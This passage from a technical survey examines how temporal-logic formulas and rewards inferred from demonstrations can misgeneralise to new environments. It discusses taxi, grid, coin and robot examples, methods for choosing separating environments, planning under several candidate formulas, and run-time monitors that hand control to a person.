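A deadline makes the difference greater. If the agent has only five moves, no route satisfies F g ∧ G ¬n, so a planner given that formula can report that the task is impossible, while a planner given F g crosses the hazard and reports success.

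Chou and colleagues learned an incomplete coffee formula from a single floor plan. It has the same weakness, because it lacks the rule that coffee comes before the goal. On their other floor plan, breaking that rule improved the planning objective, so a planner using the incomplete formula would have tended to break it. They did not deploy the incomplete formula there.

### Planners that search further than the demonstrator

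The ambiguity can also matter when the environment stays the same but the planner finds routes that the demonstrator missed. Suppose one route in a thousand through a large building is a shortcut across a hazard, and every other route is longer and safe. For each demonstration, a demonstrator whose task is F g thinks of ten routes at random and takes the shortest. It finds a shortcut about 1% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that none of its first 100 demonstrations crosses the hazard. In that case, the recordings look just like those of a demonstrator that avoids the hazard on purpose.

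Suppose the task included avoiding the hazard, but the learner infers F g. A planner that compares 10,000 random routes has a 99.995% chance of finding a shortcut through the hazard, and will take it. Nothing in the demonstrations indicated this behaviour, because following the hazard rule and searching only a limited number of routes would have produced the same runs.

A learner can infer the hazard rule from the demonstrator passing up a lower-cost route only if it knows how thoroughly the demonstrator searched. In their robot-arm experiment, Chou and colleagues allowed for human demonstrations that cost up to 1.7 times the optimum. A lower-cost path therefore counted as evidence of a rule only if it cost less than 1/1.7, or 59%, of the demonstration. A planner that found paths costing 30% less than the human's could use ones that this test had not ruled out.

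A stricter threshold would identify more forbidden paths, but it would also treat some routes as forbidden when the demonstrator simply had not thought of them. In the building, a learner that assumed a perfect search would infer a hazard rule from the 100 runs even if the task was only F g. The robot would then take longer routes than necessary.

### Labels that change their meaning

The labelling function can also change. With the original taxi software, g could instead come from a location sensor that reports whether the taxi is on the destination square. This would change the set of feasible traces, even though every state, action and transition would stay the same.

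An empty taxi can satisfy F g by driving to the destination, as it could after the software update. It can also drive on afterwards, producing a trace such as {} {g} {}, which satisfies F g but violates G F g. The new sensor therefore also separates these two formulas, which the software update left equivalent.

Even the formula with the pickup, F(p ∧ F g), is no longer adequate. A taxi that collects the passenger and drives past the destination without stopping produces a trace such as {} {p} {p, g} {p}, which satisfies the formula. Resolving the original ambiguity would not have prevented this failure, because the proposition g no longer means what the teacher meant by it.

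Changing which places have a label is also the normal way to reuse a formula. The formula for the coffee task carries over to any floor plan where someone can point out the mug, the coffee machine, the goal and the obstacles, as long as each name still refers to the same kind of thing.

A learner can assign names wrongly if it has to infer them. In another experiment by Chou and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner had to infer both the formula and the location of each proposition. After one demonstration, it swapped the names of the building and one of the regions, so the learned formula required a visit to p₄, the proposition meant for the building, and forbade one of the regions.

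On the original site this mostly affects naming, because the learned locations are swapped too. If an engineer applied the formula to a new site and used p₄ for the building there, the quadrotor would have to fly into it. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the correct formula. Chou and colleagues also point out that supplying the labels removes the ambiguity.

### Constraints that depend on the dynamics

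A car travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 50 metres. The set of states from which a crash is inevitable, called the backward reachable tube, is therefore much larger on ice, although the wall is in the same place.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that, under fixed dynamics, the best policies for avoiding a failure set are exactly the best policies for avoiding its backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable. A policy that never fails cannot enter the tube, and a policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.

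The paper also explains why a common learning method picks the tube. The method first trains an agent to pursue the known reward without any constraint. It then trains a classifier to tell the states this agent visits from those the expert visits. In the ideal case, the classifier gives a state s the score

ln( ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. Both act with some randomness, so the agent visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. Inside the tube, ρ_expert is zero and the score is infinite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

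To test this without the ideal assumptions, the researchers simulated a car, described by its position and heading, with a round obstacle of radius 1. The speed and turning controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a less agile one. Disturbances of up to 0.6 could push both versions in either direction. The learner received about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and the researchers computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver.

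The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car that produced the demonstrations. The paper attributes the imperfect match to demonstrations that covered some parts of the state space poorly. For the agile car, the tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. The paper suggests that the difference between tube and obstacle had escaped notice because earlier studies often used agile systems. The experiment covers one kind of car and one obstacle, with results averaged over three random seeds.

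The paper analyses transfer to different dynamics mathematically but does not test it experimentally. A constraint learned from a less agile system will make a more agile one too cautious. In the braking example, a car that learned its constraint on ice would stay 50 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, even on a dry road where 10 metres would be enough. If a task required it to pass 30 metres from the wall at that speed, the car would find no acceptable plan.

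Transfer in the other direction is less of a problem for a planner that knows the new dynamics and looks ahead. On ice, it would brake early enough to keep out of the tube learned on the dry road. The paper predicts some excess caution when a moderately agile system passes its constraint to a less agile one, but its assumptions seem to rule this out. Under those assumptions, the less agile system has the larger tube. If that system is outside its own tube, it can stay outside forever, so it can also avoid the smaller tube. The learned constraint therefore forbids nothing that was still safe. However, an alarm that sounds only when the car enters the learned tube would be dangerous on ice, because it would sound 40 metres too late.

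The two constraints are G ¬c and G ¬t, where c means "crashed" and t means "in the tube". Safe runs satisfy both, but the formulas are not equivalent relative to the environment, because a recording that stops mid-skid satisfies G ¬c and violates G ¬t. If a teacher labelled such a recording, the label would distinguish the two constraints.

The paper qualifies its result because its experiments learned constraints from raw positions and headings. Arguments that learned rewards transfer well often assume features that do not depend on the dynamics, and constraints learned from such features might transfer better too. A proposition such as "touching the wall" is such a feature, but it helps only if the learner has no reason to prefer a formula about braking distance that fits the demonstrations equally well.

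### When only the probabilities change

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows how badly a reward can transfer even if it fits all the old data. It concerns S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. Let R₁ be the true reward, let τ₁ and τ₂ be the old and new transition probabilities, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. According to their Theorem 4.2, some redistribution R₂ of R₁ under τ₁ satisfies

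E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof treats each such state-action pair separately. The rewards for the pair's possible outcomes must satisfy two linear equations, one fixing their average under τ₁ and the other fixing it under τ₂. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so if the two sets differ, neither is a multiple of the other. The equations are therefore independent and have a solution.

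A coin flip is enough to show this. The old coin is fair, and the new one lands on heads 70% of the time.

| Reward for heads | Reward for tails | Average with the old coin | Average with the new coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −250.75 | 251.75 | 0.5 | −100 |

A demonstrator would behave identically under all three rewards with the old coin, but flipping the new coin is disastrous under the third reward. The theorem applies to demonstrations from optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising agents, because their behaviour depends only on these averages.

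The result depends on extreme rewards. If both rewards were between 0 and 1, the new average would be between 0.3 and 0.7. Smaller changes in the coin require larger rewards for the same effect. If the new coin landed on heads 51% of the time, an average of −100 would require rewards of about −5,000 for heads and 5,000 for tails.

The theorem also relies on rewards that can depend on the successor state, which here is the side the coin lands on. Otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues warn that restricting rewards to the current state and action makes an assumption about the demonstrator that may be false. It is false for a demonstrator who cares whether the coin lands heads.

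The ambiguity remains if the reward is given a step later, in the state where the coin shows heads, so that the reward again depends only on the current state and action. With a fair coin, a reward of 1 in the heads state makes flipping just as attractive as a reward of 1 in the tails state would. The ambiguity has only changed form, from redistribution to potential shaping averaged over the outcomes.

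The problem is milder for formulas, because they don't allow extreme rewards. With the new coin, a flip satisfies F h 70% of the time and F t 30% of the time. The difference can still matter if the agent has to choose between two coins that used to be fair, one of which now lands heads 70% of the time and the other tails 70% of the time. If the task is F h but the agent plans for F t, it picks the coin that favours tails and succeeds 30% of the time instead of 70%.

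A small change can also have only a limited effect. Suppose the probability of any set of outcomes changes by at most ε for every action. Then the chance that a given policy satisfies a formula within n actions changes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Two formulas that had equal chances before the change can therefore differ by at most twice that amount. For one flip with ε = 0.2, this gives 40 percentage points, exactly the gap between F h and F t. The limit is of little use for long runs, because it is already 91 points with ε = 0.02 and 30 actions.

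### Tests in changed environments

Few experiments have deployed an inferred temporal formula in an environment different from that of the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe how the alternative, a learned reward, can fail after such a change. They fitted a reward based on three features (lava, recharging tiles and being wet) to demonstrations in a grid. In the original grid, the best path for this reward reached a recharging tile and avoided the lava. When they removed one recharging tile and kept the reward the same, the best path crossed the lava, although a safe path was available.

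The discount factor of 0.69 helps explain this. A reward that arrives five steps later counts for 16% as much, so a short path across the lava can be worth more than a longer safe one. A formula that forbids lava does not allow this trade-off, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that specifications are robust to this kind of change.

The comparison does not show that an *inferred* formula would have avoided the lava. The programmers had already given the robot the lava rule, whereas the danger of lava had to be learned from demonstrations alone for the reward. The paper also argues that the formula is robust but does not test it in the altered grid. The argument is sound if the planner has the complete formula and a path that satisfies it, but the ambiguity is about whether the planner has the complete formula.

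Chou and colleagues come closer to a direct test. After learning the full coffee task from two floor plans, they used the formula to plan a path on a third. The path visited the mug, the coffee machine and the goal in the right order and avoided the obstacles. The planner was given every location, so this tested only the logical structure of the task. The test was a single path, with no success rate over many floor plans. The researchers also planned paths for the robot arm from new starting positions and for the quadrotor with new starts and goals, but in the same kitchen and building as the demonstrations.

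More recent work on learning formulas has measured success in other ways, such as by comparing learned formulas with the true ones, as Fahim and colleagues do. A formula that exactly matches the true one would remain correct in any environment where the propositions kept their meaning, but one that is only closer to it might still differ from it on traces that a new environment makes possible.

There is more data on constraints that are not written as formulas. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) studied a simulated robot that carries an object on a tray and must keep it within 15 degrees of upright. The learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then trained new policies under the learned constraint and tested them in 6,000 settings, with the original object and two new ones that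 behaved differently on the tray.

Their method separates the demonstrator's reward into a part for reaching the destination and a remainder that serves as the constraint. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of the tests, and with the new objects it beat the next best method by up to 72%. Three of the older methods performed similarly to one another when the starts and goals resembled those in the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suggest that the constraints these methods learned still contained parts of the original task, which interfered with the new one. On a real robot arm, their own method learned from the bar and then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it too far.

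## How can the formulas be separated, or the harm limited, before deployment?

If two formulas are equivalent relative to E, more demonstrations in E cannot separate them. A demonstration in a second environment E′ can separate them only if some trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other is feasible in E′. Unless someone labels the traces, the demonstrator must also behave differently in E′ depending on which formula it is following.

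### Demonstrations in a second environment

Suppose a taxi driver needs 14 actions to fetch and deliver a passenger, and the pickup is the sixth. Suppose also that a bus is added, which takes the passenger to the destination if nobody has picked them up, and arrives there after 30 actions. The trace {} … {} {g} becomes feasible, so a label could separate F g from F(p ∧ F g). But under either formula, a driver who wants to finish as early as possible delivers the passenger before the bus would, so the demonstrations stay the same.

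If the bus instead collects the passenger at the seventh action and arrives at the eighth, a driver whose task is F g waits for the bus, while one whose task is F(p ∧ F g) still fetches the passenger. Whether the demonstration distinguishes the two formulas therefore depends on the bus timetable, which is not part of either formula.

When formulas already disagree on feasible traces, a change in the demonstrator's behaviour is enough to separate them. In the nine-square grid, blocking the corridor shows whether the demonstrator cares about the hazard. Replacing a fair coin with a biased one can show whether a noisy demonstrator wants heads or tails.

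### Choosing environments as a covering problem

With more than two candidate formulas, the aim is to find the smallest set of environments such that, for every pair of formulas, demonstrations in at least one environment would separate them. This is an instance of set cover, which is hard to solve exactly. A greedy method that repeatedly adds the environment separating the most remaining pairs needs at most about 1 + ln m times the minimum number of environments, where m is the number of pairs.

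F g, F(p ∧ F g) and G F g are all equivalent in the original taxi world. Suppose the learner can use either the environment with the early bus or one with no bus and two gates at the destination. Guards at the near gate turn the passenger away after one step, which makes g false again. The passenger can stay at the far gate, which is four moves further on. The driver does not know when the recording will end.

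| Task | Early bus | Two gates |
|---|---|---|
| F g | Waits for the bus | Takes the passenger to the near gate |
| F(p ∧ F g) | Fetches the passenger | Takes the passenger to the near gate |
| G F g | Waits for the bus | Takes the passenger to the far gate |

The bus separates F(p ∧ F g) from the other two formulas, and the gates separate G F g from the other two. Together, but not alone, the two environments separate all three pairs. The learner may not need both, since a driver who fetches the passenger despite the bus has already revealed the task.

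A single environment with both gates and a bus to the near gate would also be enough to separate the formulas. Only a driver with the task G F g would take the passenger to the far gate, and only a driver with the task F g would never pick the passenger up. All of this assumes that the intended formula is among the candidates and that p and g mean the same thing in every environment.

### Choosing environments for rewards

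Amin and Singh study how a learner can infer an unknown reward function by choosing the environments in which it observes an agent. They show that if the learner can set the transition probabilities freely and sees the agent's whole policy each time, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

The method first finds the best and worst states through knockout tournaments. In each contest, the agent can stay in one state or switch to another. With d states, one environment can hold d/2 contests. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, choosing to stay shows that the state's reward is at least 1 − α. Varying α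 gives a binary search, which can be run for all states at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the search.

When the learner can choose only from a fixed set of environments, as is usually the case, Amin and Singh use a greedy rule that picks the environment that rules out the largest volume of reward functions in the worst case. If some strategy guarantees a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of it with n ln(V/ε) environments, where V bounds the initial volume. Their proof adapts earlier work on an interactive form of set cover. The rule also works for a finite list of formulas if one counts candidates instead of measuring volume. For the three taxi formulas, it would pick the environment with both the bus and the gates, which always leaves a single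 candidate.

The learner can sometimes change the incentives instead of the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known reward for each task to the person's own unknown reward. In its construction, the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state worth 0. If they stay, their own reward for the state plus the added reward is at least 0, so varying the added reward again gives a binary search. The number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

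In the nine-square grid, a corridor penalty equal to five extra moves would bring that route's total to 7, more than either alternative, and so reveal the same difference as the obstruction. But no penalty can make an infeasible trace feasible, so incentives alone cannot separate F g from F(p ∧ F g) in the original taxi world. Amin and colleagues describe a similar limit for rewards. If a change to the reward function alters the value of every policy by the same amount, no choice of task rewards in that environment can detect it.

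They also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, where the person gives a demonstration only if the agent's policy falls short by more than ε. Their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, and every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) in the worst case. An agent could therefore resolve the ambiguity while it works, if someone notices each mistake and none of them does too much harm.

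### Selecting the most informative environment

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose environments when each demonstration is expensive. In any one environment, some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, do not affect the expert's behaviour. The directions at right angles to these changes form the environment's identifiable subspace, and demonstrations provide information only about the part of the reward in this subspace.

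For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's policy responds to a change of the reward in each direction. Let H be the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far. The learner next chooses the environment with the largest value of

‖ H^(−1/2) · H_P · H^(−1/2) ‖,

where the norm is the largest eigenvalue and the inverse covers only identifiable directions. An environment scores highly if it is informative about something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Suppose the reward has two weights, and the learner has 10 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. An environment that adds 2 units about the first scores 2/10 = 0.2, while one that adds 0.5 about the second scores 0.5, so the learner chooses the second environment.

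The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner has to estimate them. The full method therefore starts with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn. The experiments used a determinant-based variant of the score.

In one experiment, the learner had to infer the rewards of three goals and could choose among 100 mazes with 49 squares each. Active selection without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The paper's guarantees cover only the version with a warm-up, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

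A second experiment tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The learner had 100 demonstrations from a set of ten randomly generated environments. In some sets, all ten differed from one another about equally, while in others some were much more alike than the rest. The table gives the worst loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

| Where the expert demonstrated | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
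|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differed to a similar degree, almost all the improvement came from using more than one, and how the learner chose among them made little difference. Active selection helped more when some environments were nearly redundant. These were small simulated problems, and the learner was given the expected level of randomness in the expert's actions.

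Even the best selection of environments leaves a bias if a new environment depends on directions of the reward that none of the available environments identify. The paper's bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that only a different set of environments can reduce. Similarly, if a delivery requires a pickup in every available taxi world, F g and F(p ∧ F g) remain equivalent whichever worlds the learner chooses.

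In the maze experiment, the learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, an expert who maximises reward plus entropy moves at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than the others. The learner can therefore use an unsolvable maze to rule out many rewards at once.

An unsolvable maze is less useful for some formulas. If g is unreachable, the expert moves at random under both F g and F g ∧ G ¬n, because both formulas are false whatever it does. A penalty for entering n would still affect behaviour in that maze, because it lowers the total reward whether or not the expert reaches g. The maze could still separate F g from F(g ∨ m), where m marks a reachable square, since an expert with the second task would head for m.

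### Questions about traces that cannot happen

Someone who knows the task's purpose can judge a run that nobody could demonstrate. For example, they can say whether it would be acceptable for the passenger to reach the destination without ever having been in the taxi. That run is the trace {} {g}, which satisfies F g but not F(p ∧ F g), so their answer separates the two formulas without a bus or a second environment.

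A learner could first find the target's class relative to E, as Roy and Huang's learner does, and then choose within that class by asking about infeasible traces. If the remaining candidates have K different meanings, this takes at most K − 1 further questions.

This order also limits the damage from wrong answers, because a mistake at this stage can affect planning only in a new environment, not in E.

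Many infeasible traces would make poor questions. Nobody can sensibly say whether {} {p, g} is acceptable, or whether the empty trace is, though only the empty trace separates G F a from F G a. It is better to list environments where the robot might plausibly work and run the product search in them. Each trace the search finds could occur in one of those environments, and nobody has to build the environment to ask about the trace.

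A bare trace may also leave out details the teacher needs to answer the question. The trace {} {g} could describe a passenger who took the bus or a passenger whose arrival the software recorded by mistake. A teacher might accept the first and reject the second, so the question has to describe how the event came about.

A teacher can give a learner general rules instead of individual traces. Roy and Huang's learner can ask whether a requirement is missing and, if so, what it is. If the teacher answers that the passenger must ride in the taxi, the hint is F p. This hint could rule out F g, because F g does not imply F p on arbitrary traces. In the taxi world, however, the learner would keep F g, because it checks hints only against short feasible traces, and every feasible trace without a pickup also lacks a delivery. It would rule out F g if it checked the hint against arbitrary short traces.

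Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work, so their experiments provide little evidence about how reliable people's answers would be. Errors would accumulate quickly in a learner that permanently discards candidates. If a person misjudges one hypothetical trace in ten, the chance of at least one error in five questions is 41%. If the errors are independent, asking each question three times, for a total of 15, and taking the majority answer would reduce this to 13%. But a person who has misunderstood what g means will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

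### Acting on several formulas at once

A planner doesn't have to choose between the formulas if one plan can satisfy them all. Fetching the passenger satisfies both F g and F(p ∧ F g), and going around the hazard satisfies F g with or without the hazard rule. Such a plan can take more actions, though. With the early bus, the cautious driver needs 14 actions instead of 8.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, start from a probability for each candidate formula and compare four ways to act on these probabilities:

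- satisfy the most likely formula,
- satisfy as many formulas as possible,
- maximise the total probability of the satisfied formulas, which they call minimum regret,
- drop the least likely formulas, up to a chosen total risk, and apply the previous rule to the rest.

They tested three of these rules on a robot that had to place eight objects on a dinner table. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be stacked in that order, which left 6,720 valid orders for all eight objects. An earlier method had produced 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations. The true formula was the fourth most likely, and the most likely one lacked a rule about the order.

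| Planning rule | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215, some invalid |
| Up to 30% risk | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Up to 10% risk | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

Having the robot consider just three formulas eliminated almost all the violations, even though the true formula was not one of them. The more formulas the robot tried to satisfy, the fewer different orders it used. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between creativity and risk.

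*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a smaller example with a fork, a bowl and a plate, in which one formula has probability 0.3 and the other 0.7. The run that best fits both formulas places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves out the fork.

Planning with the learner's probabilities requires care when formulas are equivalent relative to the environment, because no demonstration changes the ratio between those probabilities. Suppose the learner initially halves a formula's probability for every extra symbol. F g has two symbols and F(p ∧ F g) has five, so F g starts out eight times as likely and stays that way. If these are the only candidates, F g has a probability of 89%. A planner that is set to accept a 20% risk would drop the pickup requirement, even though the requirement's 11% probability reflects only the learner's preference for short formulas.

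A handwritten formula can be ambiguous in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about rewards, treating a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In the taxi example, an engineer who wanted F(p ∧ F g) could have written F g and seen nothing go wrong.

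The method therefore computes a probability for each possible true reward and plans cautiously in new environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of each whole run. Only the whole-run version makes sense for formulas, because a single state can't satisfy or violate a rule about order.

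### When caution is not enough

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without probabilities. They consider the set R of all rewards that fit the data and choose the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over x of ( max over r in R of loss(r, x) ).

The resulting value, called uninformativeness, measures how badly the best cautious choice could turn out. For formulas, the loss can be the best possible chance of success minus the plan's chance. With the early bus, fetching the passenger has a loss of 0 under both F g and F(p ∧ F g) if nothing goes wrong on the way, so no further questions are necessary unless time matters.

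In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, a learner has to estimate how much a person prefers one way of driving to another. Six pieces of feedback left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback can be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

A robot can't play safe by satisfying every formula that fits the demonstrations if those formulas conflict. Suppose no fire alarm sounded during the demonstrations. Let a mean that the alarm is sounding and s that the robot is standing still. G(a → X s) requires the robot to be still one step after the alarm sounds, while G(a → X ¬s) requires it to be moving. Both fit every demonstration because a was never true. If the alarm sounds and the run continues, the robot must violate one of them.

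If the robot could have satisfied either rule on its own, any fixed choice has a worst-case loss of 1, and choosing by coin toss reduces it only to 1/2. For such cases, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. Here, asking the teacher one question about what to do after an alarm would be enough.

A planner can use the formulas' probabilities to make a decision in such cases, but the formulas still conflict. Shah and colleagues give an example with three formulas. Two of them, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, forbid the agent from visiting a place that the third, with a probability of 0.8, requires it to visit. A planner that satisfies as many formulas as possible keeps the agent away and has a 20% chance of satisfying the correct formula. A planner that minimizes regret sends the agent there and has an 80% chance.

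### Monitoring for departures from the original environment

A monitor can check at run time whether the original environment E could have produced the current trace. It keeps a set of the states that E could be in, which at first contains only the start state. After each step, it finds every state reachable from this set in one action and keeps those whose label matches the new step. If none are left, E could not have produced the trace, and the monitor hands control to a person. In the taxi world, it never tracks more than 101 states.

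Until the monitor raises an alert, the verdict on the run so far is the same for all formulas that are equivalent relative to E. If the taxi software starts to count an empty drop-off as a delivery, the monitor raises an alert as soon as g appears without an earlier p.

By then the taxi has already made the trip without the passenger. A sensor that misses a real pickup would also cause a false alert. With a model of the new environment, an engineer could run the same check on the planned route and find the problem before the taxi leaves.

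The monitor does not detect the blocked corridor, and would not even if it tracked squares and moves instead of labels. The obstruction would be revealed if the robot tried to enter the corridor and stayed where it was, but a planner with an up-to-date map never sends the robot into it. The monitor also does not detect a biased coin.

One could instead compare each run with the demonstrations and raise an alert for anything new. This would catch the robot on its way across the hazard, but it would also stop a robot that took the safe route around the bottom, which no demonstrator had used either.

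A more selective monitor would keep a list of all the formulas that fit the data and raise an alert when a plan satisfies some of them and violates others. If the list included both F g and F g ∧ G ¬n, the monitor would flag the route across the hazard and allow the detour. Roy and Huang's learner discards the rival formulas that are equivalent to its hypothesis, but there are few enough of them to store, so it would need only a small change to support this monitor. The monitor would still miss any requirement that no formula on the list expresses.

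Handing over to a person also works only if the robot can safely wait. The first monitor would react to the fire alarm at once, since a was never true in the original environment. But when the two rules differ on whether the robot should keep moving, stopping to ask already follows one of them.
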